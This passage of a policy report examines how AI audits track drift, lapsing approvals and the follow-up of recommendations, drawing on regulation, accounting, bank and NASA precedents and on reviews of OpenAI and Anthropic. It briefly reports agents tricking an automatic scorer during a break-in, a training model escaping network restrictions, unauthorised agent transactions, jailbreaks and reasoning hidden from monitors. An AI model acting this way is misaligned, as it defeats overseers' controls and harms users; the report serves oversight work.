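For example, OpenAI gives its agents a written confirmation policy that tells them when to ask the user before acting. The company tested GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated workplaces with and without this policy. The model made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of the relevant tests with the policy and 38.0% without it. Removing the policy, which requires no change to the model's weights, made such transactions about five times as common in these tests.

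For Astra, the rate was 4.3% with the policy and 6.8% without it. Astra depends less on the policy, probably because it learned more of the same caution in training. Auditors can use such comparisons to decide which parts of a configuration to watch most closely.

Drift is hard to see from outside because a developer can change an instruction for millions of users in minutes without renaming the product. An auditor therefore needs a record of the audited configuration and a log of every later change to it, much as Britain's nuclear regulator relies on the design reference point to track changes to a reactor design.

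### Approvals that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding and the conditions under which it remains valid. If an important assumption failed, the finding would lapse automatically. A regulator could apply the same idea to a release approval, as in this invented example.

| Condition of the approval | Change that breaks it | What happens next |
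|---|---|---|
| The model is the audited file | New weights | New tests of abilities and alignment |
| Agents use only the listed tools | A tool that can make payments | Tests of that tool before release |
| Filters miss at most 2% of a fixed set of dangerous requests | A weekly test shows 3% | Developer restores the old filter within 24 hours |
| Only vetted users get advanced cyber help | Access for all subscribers | New assessment of misuse |
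| Testers know of no universal jailbreak | Someone finds one | Fix, then a repeat of the attack |

Only the part of the approval that depends on the broken condition needs to lapse. Adding a payment tool, for example, is no reason to repeat the biology tests. Developers can restore an old prompt or filter quickly, so a lapse does not have to shut down a service that millions of people use. This does not work for published weights, and auditors should assume that some people who use the weights will remove the safeguards.

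The last row shows that an approval can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers learn new methods. Customers also add their own instructions and tools, so an approval can reasonably cover only the system as the developer supplies it and the developer's limits on what customers may change.

The rules must not discourage urgent repairs. Users would be less safe if a developer had to wait for an auditor before blocking a new attack. The developer should be able to tighten a safeguard at once and report the change within a day or so. The auditor would then check that the repair worked and had not weakened something else.

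Nobody has a satisfactory rule for what counts as a material change. A list of changes is easy to apply, but a developer can soon introduce something that isn't on it. When OpenAI launched "dots", its always-on agents, it described them as built on existing model and agent capabilities. They would not count as a change under a rule that covered only changes to the model, even though an agent that runs all day has more opportunities to do harm than one that answers a single request.

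A regulator could instead measure the effect of each change and require a new assessment if a failure rate rises by more than 10%. The developer should compare each version with the audited one, because small increases compound. Ten changes that each raise the rate by 5% raise it by 63% in total, but none would trigger an assessment if each version were compared only with the previous one. Comparison with the audited version would trigger one after the second change, when the total rise reaches 10.25%.

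Detecting a change in the failure rate also takes many runs when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 5,300 runs of each version. That is feasible with automated tests but not with a panel of human experts. The tests can also change. Within three weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests and published new results for the model. Unless the auditor keeps the old tests or runs the new ones on the audited version, nobody can tell whether a different score comes from a change in the system or in the test.

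A workable rule would probably combine a limit on the total change in measured failures with a short list of changes that always count, such as new weights or greater freedom to act. The developer would report borderline cases and the auditor would decide them, so the rule would still depend a good deal on judgement.

### Reviews after an incident

A serious incident should prompt a review of any approval whose assumptions it calls into question. The closest recent example is the independent review that followed the Hugging Face break-in, although no regulator ordered it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

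*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the narrow mandate that OpenAI and METR agreed on. The investigators examined the behaviour, reasoning and cooperation of the agents involved in the attack. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned corrections. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that related activity began in May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

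Within those limits, METR had good access. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and arranged conversations with staff. METR took no payment. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

The investigators concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack, most often to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. These findings are useful for designing tests or monitors, but a regulator can't judge from them whether OpenAI's defences were adequate. Greenblatt's summary makes no recommendations to the company, probably because the mandate excluded safeguards and corrections.

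OpenAI wrote its own report, drawing partly on the investigators' work, but the investigators did not see it before publication and were not asked to confirm it. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a crash without the airline's permission. It publishes recommendations but cannot force anyone to follow them. A regulator could give AI investigators similar independence, with a mandate to examine the safeguards and return to test the corrections.

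OpenAI tightened its controls after the break-in, but on 20 September another model in training still got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. An outside check of the new controls might have missed the gap in the network, but an unannounced drill, like the one suggested for audits before training, could have exposed the slow response.

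## How a recommendation is tracked until it is verified as done

Suppose an auditor runs such a drill and finds that staff take two and a half hours to stop a training run after an alarm. The resulting recommendation can get lost at several points before anyone verifies that the problem has been fixed.

### From recommendation to closure

The auditor has to start with a testable recommendation. If the recommendation is only to "strengthen incident response", the developer could satisfy it with a new training video. A better version would require the monitoring system, from 31 August, to pause any reinforcement learning run within five minutes of a top-severity alarm, unless the duty manager records a reason for letting it continue. The auditor should also specify the test, for example 14 unannounced drills at night. A system that fails to pause one time in five would pass three drills about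 half the time, but all 14 only about 4% of the time.

The developer then names an owner, one person with the authority to make the change. For an automatic pause, that is probably whoever runs the training cluster. A safety researcher who has to wait for engineers to find time would be a poor choice. The deadline should depend on how dangerous it is to wait. If it is far off, the developer needs a temporary measure, such as having someone on every night shift who can stop the run by hand.

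The developer also answers in writing. As in a British road safety audit, it can accept the recommendation, reject it with reasons or offer an alternative. For example, a developer worried that false alarms will halt expensive runs might propose staffing the control room around the clock instead. This is a legitimate answer as long as the auditor can still test whether the run stops within five minutes.

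When the owner reports that the work is finished, the auditor needs evidence of the change itself, which a revised policy alone does not provide. Logs from real alarms are much better evidence, and the auditor's own drills are better still. The engineer who built the pause should not approve it, because an engineer who misread the recommendation while building the fix will probably misread it again while checking it. An internal audit team can make the first check, and the outside auditor can repeat it for the most important recommendations. Proving that retraining has removed an unwanted behavior from a model is much harder than timing a five-minute limit.

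If the fix passes, the auditor closes the recommendation and notes in the record which changes would reopen it, such as a new monitoring system. Until then, the tracking system needs more labels than "open" and "closed", because with only those two, staff may well mark a recommendation "closed" just because everyone likes the plan for it. Four labels would be enough: open, planned, reported complete and verified.

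An overdue recommendation should escalate automatically, first to the responsible executive, then to the board's risk committee and finally to the regulator. Optional escalation depends on someone being willing to complain about a colleague. Extensions can be reasonable, as some were at Hinkley Point, but someone other than the recommendation's owner should grant them, and the record should keep the original deadline.

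### What the laws require

No rule in this table covers every step. The last row comes from accounting, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

| Rule | Must the company respond? | Who checks the correction? | What happens if it stays undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Nobody has to | Fines only for breaking the Act or the developer's framework |
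| California AB 1405 | No | Nobody has to | Nothing under this law |
| FRONTIER Act bill, yearly auditor | No | Nobody has to | Fines only for breaking the Act or the developer's framework |
| FRONTIER Act bill, IVO | Within 14 days | The IVO judges the plan, and the government can order a later check | Possible supplemental report; emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
| EU Digital Services Act | Within one month, with reasons for any refusal | In practice, the next yearly auditor | The Commission can fine the underlying breach |
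| PCAOB rule | Only to keep the criticism private | The PCAOB | Publication after 12 months |

**Illinois.** The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, as passed by both chambers, requires the auditor's report to contain "any recommendations" for improving compliance. It does not require the developer to answer or act on them. The penalties cover five failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false statement, skipping the audit, not reporting an incident, and breaking the developer's own framework. If a recommendation concerns a breach of the framework, the developer has a reason to act on it, but any fine would be for the breach, not for ignoring the recommendation. If it concerns a weakness that the framework doesn't mention, the developer can ignore it without penalty under the bill.

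The Act requires closer follow-up when an employee raises a concern. A large developer must let staff report dangers anonymously and must give the person who reported one monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. It must also share these reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The Act does not require the same follow-up for audit recommendations. The developer has to keep the full version of each audit report, and the next year's auditor may read it, but the auditor has no express duty to check whether the developer carried out its recommendations.

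**California.** According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must describe, "if appropriate", measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. The report must also state the audit's limits, including any gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor gives the report to the company, which has no duty under this law to reply, publish it or carry out the measures. Any pressure to do so has to come from elsewhere. The law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests that investors ask how a company corrected its deficiencies and follow up on any that remain unresolved.

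### Refusals in public: the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor rates compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the rating is negative or positive with comments, the auditor should normally add a recommendation and a suggested timeframe.

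The company has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out how it will carry out the recommendations. According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, it must justify not carrying out any recommendation and describe any alternative measures it has taken. Companies publish these reports with confidential passages removed. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that nineteen providers published reports from the first round of audits at the end of 2024.

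The official rules on EUR-Lex include a template for the implementation report. For a planned measure, the company gives milestones, performance indicators and timing. For a completed measure, it gives the date and the result, and explains why the result amounts to compliance. AI regulators could copy most of this template.

A company can fill in a good reporting form and still count unverified corrections as done. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to audits of five services by the accounting firm EY, which examined 352 obligations and gave 21 negative ratings. Google reports that it has corrected 18 of the 21 problems. It corrected 11 during the audit, and EY assessed those corrections. It made the other seven changes after the audited period, so readers have only Google's word for them until EY returns. Google's summary counts all 18 as "remediated", but an auditor's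 tracking system would list 11 as verified and seven as reported complete.

YouTube corrected one part of an EY finding but promised only to assess the rest. EY found that 23 sets of terms were missing in two official EU languages and that one other set was missing in 16. In June 2025, YouTube published that one set in all 24 languages and supplied links, so anyone can check. For the other 23, EY recommended publishing the missing translations. YouTube replied that it would "assess those policies" and then act "to the extent necessary and appropriate", so it could assess them and still translate nothing. Under the DSA, YouTube should have had to give reasons for a refusal, but its reply is not quite a refusal.

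Auditors can cause this vagueness themselves. EY recommended that Google Play "should consider" offering its tool for reporting illegal content to all users of its Android store app. Google could comply by discussing the change without making it. Britain's road authorities ban the word "consider" from recommendations, and AI regulators should do the same.

The company may also define what counts as done. Google, for example, promised to summarise a shopping policy in line with its own benchmark for the policy's "main elements". DSA Observatory considers it useful to disclose such benchmarks, and this report agrees because outsiders can then challenge them. The auditor should agree the benchmark for an AI developer's safeguards before the work starts.

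Follow-up also depends on the auditor reaching a conclusion. The firm BDO audited the social network X, formerly Twitter, in 2025 and made no recommendations, so nearly every field in the ten entries of X's implementation report (X, 2025) reads "Not applicable". BDO also gave no opinion on ten obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risks. BDO said it lacked documents about the Commission's reasons. As a result, there was nothing to track on the subjects that worried the regulator most. A law on AI audits should state that an open investigation does not excuse the auditor from testing the same subject.

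### Twelve months to avoid publication

When inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) criticise an accounting firm's quality controls, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 keeps that part of the inspection report private for 12 months. The criticism stays private if the firm addresses it to the board's satisfaction in that time. Otherwise the board publishes it, although the firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review the board's decision.

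The deadline and known penalty therefore give the firm a reason to send in evidence. The board, which did not design the firm's controls, decides whether that evidence is good enough. However, the board has said that it looks for substantial, good-faith progress, and that a favourable decision does not mean the firm has fully fixed the problem. A criticism can therefore stay private permanently even if part of the work is never finished.

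Enforcement can also be slow. In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticisms of this kind about one of the four largest firms for the first time. The firm was Deloitte, and the criticisms came from a report the board had written more than three years earlier, in May 2008.

An AI regulator could use the same method with a much shorter deadline. It could not publish everything, since describing an unrepaired security hole would help attackers, but it could announce only that a developer is 30 days overdue on a serious security recommendation. Developers would probably dislike such a notice almost as much as publication of the details. The FRONTIER Act would not create this incentive, because very large developers would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days whether or not they had corrected anything.

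### A recommendation under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act sets out the most detailed sequence of the AI laws and bills, but only for very large developers. The table shows how the automatic pause would work under the bill's text as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. The developer and its conduct are invented, and the example assumes that both sides take all the time they are allowed.

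| Day | Date | Step in the bill | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 June | IVO sends its assessment to the developer and the Under Secretary | It recommends an automatic pause by 31 August |
| 14 | 15 June | Developer describes what it "has taken or intends to take" as action | It says it will build the pause on time |
| 21 | 22 June | IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate | It finds the plan adequate |
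| 30 | 1 July | Developer reports to the Under Secretary and publishes the redacted assessment | The report includes the favourable opinion |
| 91 | 31 August | None | The engineers are busy with a launch, and the pause does not exist |
| 101 | 10 September | IVO decides that the developer's earlier statement is no longer accurate | It has asked to see the pause working |
| 108 | 17 September | IVO sends a supplemental report | It repeats the recommendation |
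| 115 | 24 September | Developer replies | It promises the pause by 30 November |
| 122 | 1 October | IVO gives another opinion | It finds the new plan adequate |
| 129 | 8 October | Developer sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary | Training runs still do not pause |

A promise could be mistaken for a completed action at three points in the first month, and again in the autumn. On day 14, the developer can put finished work and plans in one list, because the wording "has taken or intends to take" covers both. On day 21, the IVO judges both by the same standard, so a lead partner can sign a favourable opinion about a pause that nobody has built. By day 30, the Under Secretary has a report with that signature attached, which a busy official could easily take to mean that the problem is solved.

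The developer in this example might not have broken the bill's rules on assessments, which would require it to describe its actions, be truthful and cooperate. It could be fined for a material misrepresentation in the July report, but falling behind on a sincere plan is not a misrepresentation. The bill refers to "corrective action obligations" but lists no penalty for failing to carry out a recommendation.

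The timetable also depends on when the IVO checks. A diligent IVO would check on 31 August, but a less diligent one might wait until its next six-monthly report, due by 1 December. The Under Secretary could order an extra check, and the wording does not seem to limit this to the developer's usual IVO, so another licensed firm could do it. But the order is optional, and an official who believes the July report has no reason to make it.

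Outsiders would know less than they do under the DSA. The developer must publish the IVO's assessment, with redactions, but does not have to publish its own reply or the IVO's opinion of that reply. For example, the public could read that training runs take hours to stop without learning whether the developer agreed to do anything about it.

The Under Secretary could fix much of this without a new law, because the bill lets them require more information in the day-30 report. A regulation could require an owner, a due date and one of the four labels for each recommendation. It could also require two opinions from the IVO, one on the plan and one on the finished work after the due date. Applicants for an IVO licence already have to explain how they would assess whether developers carry out corrective actions, so the Under Secretary could refuse any applicant who would only read the developer's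 plan.

The bill sets out no follow-up steps for the yearly compliance audit. As in Illinois, the auditor may recommend improvements, but the developer need do nothing more with the report after publishing the redacted copy.

### Whether recommendations should bind

The example above supports making recommendations binding, because four months of correct paperwork led to no pause. A developer with a launch date will often find it easier to promise a correction than to make one. If the IVO could have ordered the pause, the engineers would have built it before the launch, or the developer would have faced a penalty on 1 September.

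But an auditor who gives orders helps design the system it audits. Suppose the IVO orders a pause that cuts power to the whole run, which destroys the logs that investigators need after an alarm. The developer can reply that it did as it was told. At the next audit, the IVO has to examine a control it specified, and can report the fault only by admitting its own mistake.

California's ban on auditors reviewing their own work covers anything they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company, according to the text at CalMatters. A recommendation to pause runs within five minutes would probably not count as design, but ten pages of specifications for the software that pauses them might. Nobody knows how much detail would count, since no auditor has yet worked under the law. A cautious auditor might write vaguer recommendations, which would be harder to verify.

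Auditors also know less about the system than the people who run it. If a private firm could halt or redesign a multibillion-dollar project, the developer would need a higher body to appeal to. An auditor chosen by the developer may also hesitate, for commercial reasons, to record a finding if every finding becomes an expensive order.

Advisory recommendations avoid most of these difficulties, and they put some pressure on developers even without legal force. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. A developer that ignored a written warning about a slow response would struggle to defend itself in court if that delay contributed to a disaster. But fear of such evidence also gives developers a reason to press their auditors for mild language, so it is an unreliable substitute for follow-up.

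Recommendations under the FRONTIER Act are advisory, but the bill still gives IVOs a reason to design remedies themselves. If a model that an IVO had verified proved unsafe, a general warning would not protect the IVO's licence, because under the bill it should have recommended a sufficient remedy. IVOs will therefore want to specify solutions in detail, and the bill leaves any resulting conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules.

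A better arrangement would require the developer to achieve a result and let its engineers choose the method. For example, the requirement could be that a top-severity alarm stops the run within five minutes. The developer could use software, night staff or both, and the auditor could test any of these without having designed it. Britain's nuclear regulator handles shortfalls in reactor designs in roughly this way.

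The regulator should also have the power to make recommendations binding. If the developer rejects a serious recommendation, the auditor and the developer could each put their case in writing, and an official could decide within, say, ten working days. The auditor would remain an expert witness, and the developer would have someone to appeal to. This requires officials who understand the subject, and they are scarce. It also works less well for findings about management, because a result such as "the board takes safety seriously" can't be tested. For those findings, the most a law can usefully require is probably a public reply.

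The FRONTIER Act lets the government bind a developer in an emergency. An order to suspend a model must describe any corrective action that could remove the imminent danger and state the criteria for lifting the order. The government can also limit an order to situations in which a named safeguard is missing. The bill reserves these rules for imminent catastrophes, but they would be sensible for any serious recommendation because the developer would know from the start what counts as closure.

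A developer could also make an ordinary recommendation enforceable by writing it into its own framework. Illinois will fine a large developer that breaks its framework, and the federal bill would do the same. If the developer adds the five-minute limit to its framework, missing the limit becomes a violation. The developer could later remove the limit, but if that were a material change to the framework, it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. Regulators could encourage auditors to ask developers to add any lasting safeguard they accept to their frameworks, though neither text requires developers to agree.

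Staged audits give regulators another way to enforce a recommendation. A regulator could bar the developer from starting its next large reinforcement learning run until it shows that the pause works. The developer would keep control of the design and could take as long as it liked. Regulators should reserve this requirement for the few recommendations that bear directly on the next stage. If dozens fell due at one hold point, the regulator would soon be extending many of the deadlines.

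## How often audit recommendations are carried out

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits American federal agencies for Congress, and the agencies carry out roughly three quarters of its recommendations within four or five years. The record for AI developers is much shorter, with only a few voluntary reviews since 2025, some known only from the developer's own account.

### Federal agencies

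GAO usually measures the share of its recommendations from a given year that agencies have implemented four years later. It waits that long because many changes need a new budget or regulation, and because in its experience a recommendation still open after four years will probably stay open. In November 2024 GAO reported a rate of 70%. Legis1, which covers Congress, reported that agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations made five years earlier by January 2026. Agencies had an extra year to implement this different set of recommendations, so the two figures don't show that they improved.

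GAO staff decide whether an agency has done enough to close a recommendation, so an agency cannot close one just by saying it has finished. But GAO also reports the share of recommendations carried out as a measure of its own performance, and it could raise that share by recommending easier changes.

The implementation rate also depends on whether partly addressed items are counted. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* gives a separate count for its work since 2011 on overlapping federal programmes, which includes proposals to Congress. By March 2026, Congress and agencies had fully addressed 1,538 of 2,148 items (72%), or 1,662 (77%) when partly addressed items are included.

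An average can also hide a bad record on the recommendations that matter most. According to Legis1, NASA had 46 open GAO recommendations in August 2026 and had made no progress for a year on the four that GAO considered priorities. These included recommendations to manage cybersecurity risks and make the costs of the Artemis moon programme clearer.

The gap between counts can be much wider when a company reports on itself. Google's replies to its Digital Services Act audits give a rate of 86% counting every correction the company reported, but 52% counting only those its auditor checked. A rate based on the replies of all the audited platforms would be sound only if later auditors had confirmed what the companies reported.

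### Silicon Valley Bank

When Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices of problems a bank is expected to fix. That was about three times as many as its peers had, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and its customers withdrew $42 billion the day before it failed.

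The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised the bank, reviewed its own conduct. It blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but concluded that supervisors who had identified weaknesses did not do enough to make the bank correct them. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who led the review, wrote in his covering letter that supervisors had failed to take "forceful enough action".

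The supervisors were slow to escalate partly because they did not fully appreciate how much more dangerous the bank's weaknesses had become after it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. The review traced this pressure partly to a change of culture under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. That explanation warrants some caution, because Barr was judging a predecessor's policy and had himself been in the post since July 2022.

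The Fed started work on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. The Fed had kept track of its findings, but no consequence followed automatically when the bank left them open. This is good evidence for escalating overdue recommendations by rule rather than by individual judgement.

The count of 31 open findings is harder to interpret. It leaves out the findings the bank had already closed, so it doesn't give an implementation rate. Some of the 31 may not have been overdue, and a stricter supervisor would have opened more. Closing all of them might not have saved the bank unless it had also sold many of its bonds or found depositors less likely to withdraw their money at the same time.

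The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended, among other things, guidance requiring supervisors of large banks to assess future risks as well as financial indicators. A supervisor who looks mainly at current results can easily leave a finding open for too long, because a profitable bank seems able to wait. Regulators could make the same mistake with an AI developer that has had no serious incidents so far.

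### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The board that investigated the accident made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before flying another shuttle.

NASA asked an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, to check whether it had carried out the recommendations. Two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, led the group. The group judged whether NASA had met the intent of each recommendation, which is a stricter test than whether NASA had completed the work it planned.

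In June 2005, the Return to Flight Task Group concluded that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 recommendations. The other three, listed in Astronomy's *Panel* (2005), were to stop debris from coming off the tank, harden the shuttle against impacts, and be able to repair the heat shield in orbit. The group said these were so difficult that NASA could not fully comply, though NASA had made real progress, and that the shortfall did not imply that the shuttle was unsafe. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), the group saw much less progress on repairs than on debris, but thought the work on debris had made repairs less urgent.

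The group could only advise, and SpaceNews reported that the decision to launch rested with NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin. He approved the launch, and Discovery lifted off on 26 July 2005. A large piece of foam broke off the tank during the launch. It missed the shuttle, and the crew landed safely, but NASA suspended flights for almost a year and removed the section of foam that the piece had come from.

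NASA implemented 80% of the recommendations, a higher rate than most federal agencies achieve, but the unfinished 20% included recommendations about the hazard that had destroyed Columbia. Anyone deciding whether a project may pass a hold point needs to know which recommendations are still open and what could happen if they stay open, and the implementation rate doesn't show either.

NASA was not necessarily wrong to resume flights before carrying out all 15 recommendations. Nobody knew how to reliably repair serious heat shield damage in orbit, so requiring all 15 first might have ended the shuttle programme. NASA had also added inspections in orbit, and the crew of a damaged shuttle could have sheltered on the International Space Station. These were reasonable substitutes, but they would have protected the crew only after debris had struck.

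The group's timing was a clearer fault, because it published its final report in August, after Discovery had flown. Some members criticised NASA's preparations in an annex, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. An AI regulator should want to read such dissent before deciding whether a developer can start a training run or release a model.

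### OpenAI's open-weight model

In AI, only one case has both a count of recommendations and published reasons for refusing some of them. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, the company retrained copies of it to see how much a malicious user could improve its biological and cyber abilities. OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods.

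According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) published its own assessment of what happened to the 17 it contributed.

| Whose recommendations, and who counted | High urgency | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, counted by OpenAI | 9 of 12 | 2 of 10 | 11 of 22 |
| METR alone, counted by METR | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

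OpenAI gave priority to the recommendations the reviewers considered urgent, which is the right approach when not all of them will be carried out. But its rules excluded the most demanding proposals. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and the testing methods, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights at all. A 50% rate on such a restricted list can't be compared with GAO's 70% over four years.

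OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight. They probably differ on METR's request for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached "High" capability, the level of danger that the tests were meant to detect. OpenAI's model card lists this recommendation as implemented because the company had clarified its paper. METR calls it partly addressed because OpenAI still had not published the criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them.

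METR's count is more useful here because outsiders cannot tell whether a model is above a threshold they cannot see, even if the company has described its process carefully.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations and published its reasons:

- One reviewer wanted every test run with software that gives the model several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
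- Another wanted OpenAI to leave a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures out of its danger threshold, because the test covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI answered that removing it would leave a major gap.
- The third proposal was a comparison of how refusals affect the scores of open and closed models. OpenAI's earlier tests had found that, with one exception, closed models did not refuse the harmless substitute tasks, so it expected to learn little.

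These replies are specific enough for another expert to challenge. The second also shows why an auditor should not expect every recommendation to be carried out. METR had asked for more checks on the same laboratory test, so OpenAI could hardly have satisfied both reviewers. The model card does not give reasons for refusing eight less urgent recommendations, although METR reports that OpenAI explained its refusals to them.

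METR checked the urgent recommendations by reading OpenAI's published paper, which is better than accepting the company's list, but it did not repeat the experiments. It also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR states that this did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. The reference concerned the request for clear criteria, the one urgent recommendation that METR considered unfinished, so readers lost some of the evidence about it.

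These terms are normal for OpenAI. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviews and approves outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The company also offers to pay the assessors, and the payment never depends on the result.

### Weaknesses reported by government testers

Developers have acted faster when government institutes report security weaknesses, which they can often fix without changing their policies. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination succeeded about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company fixed both weaknesses within one business day.

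OpenAI does not mention CAISI repeating the attack afterwards, so an auditor's tracking system would list both corrections as "reported complete", the step before "verified". Making the corrections in one day is still impressive, and it would have been dangerous to leave the weaknesses open while arranging a retest.

Starting in May 2025, Britain's AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, then retested them after OpenAI had strengthened them. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforces its policies or retraining its filters.

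OpenAI does not state how many of the reports led to a completed correction, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. It does report the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding an attack that worked on every part of the system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. This is arguably more informative than a count of closed reports, because it measures how hard the system is to attack.

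Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of the filters Anthropic uses to detect attempts to get forbidden help from its models. The company patched some of the weaknesses they found. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. It was still using another jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published the account. A closure rate would count the redesign and the smallest patch equally, although the redesign probably prevented many attacks that nobody had tried yet.

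OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts on the same day in September 2025, and each chose what to include. The accounts are credible evidence that developers can correct reported weaknesses quickly, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so, since a company has little reason to publicise a report it ignored.

Retesting can also fail for technical reasons. A configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that OpenAI had fixed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

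Even if developers fixed every reported weakness, a good deal of risk would remain, because testers can report only the weaknesses they have found. The UK government reported that AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although safeguards were improving.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the nearest AI equivalent to an auditor returning to the same company. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion but found weaknesses in the argument (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

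An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. Some of these 12 issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 (48%) no longer appeared. Anthropic also addressed points that METR had raised in conversation or in other messages.

Most of these issues were faults in a written argument. Anthropic could resolve one by adding evidence or withdrawing a claim, which, unlike repairing a filter, need not make the model any safer. Such corrections are still worth making if managers rely on the argument to decide how to use the model.

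METR's questioning led to one important correction. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where a monitor would look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

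METR also recommended that, for later reports, Anthropic keep better records of incidents, test its monitors against known examples of bad behaviour, and make more predictions about what new models would be able to do. Another recommendation was to develop ways to establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that can complete tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

METR had a chance to return to these subjects in March 2026, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic supplied a revised report six days later. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review, but six significant issues remained. This time it prepared both versions for publication and listed every issue it had removed.

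METR did not review its 2025 recommendations one by one, but it raised several of the same subjects again. It found too few testable predictions about long tasks and very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do. It also recommended testing Anthropic's monitoring systems by attacking them, and extending the monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it.

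Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. In the final count, none believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Five had originally thought this likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured them, and asked for a more rigorous method.

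Anthropic may have acted on a recommendation that METR later repeated, because Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4 and the same request now required harder tests. But METR also noticed that the new report left out an assumption stated explicitly in the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. An auditor who read only the new report would have missed the omission. The argument about sabotage at other companies depended on this assumption, and METR asked Anthropic to put it back.

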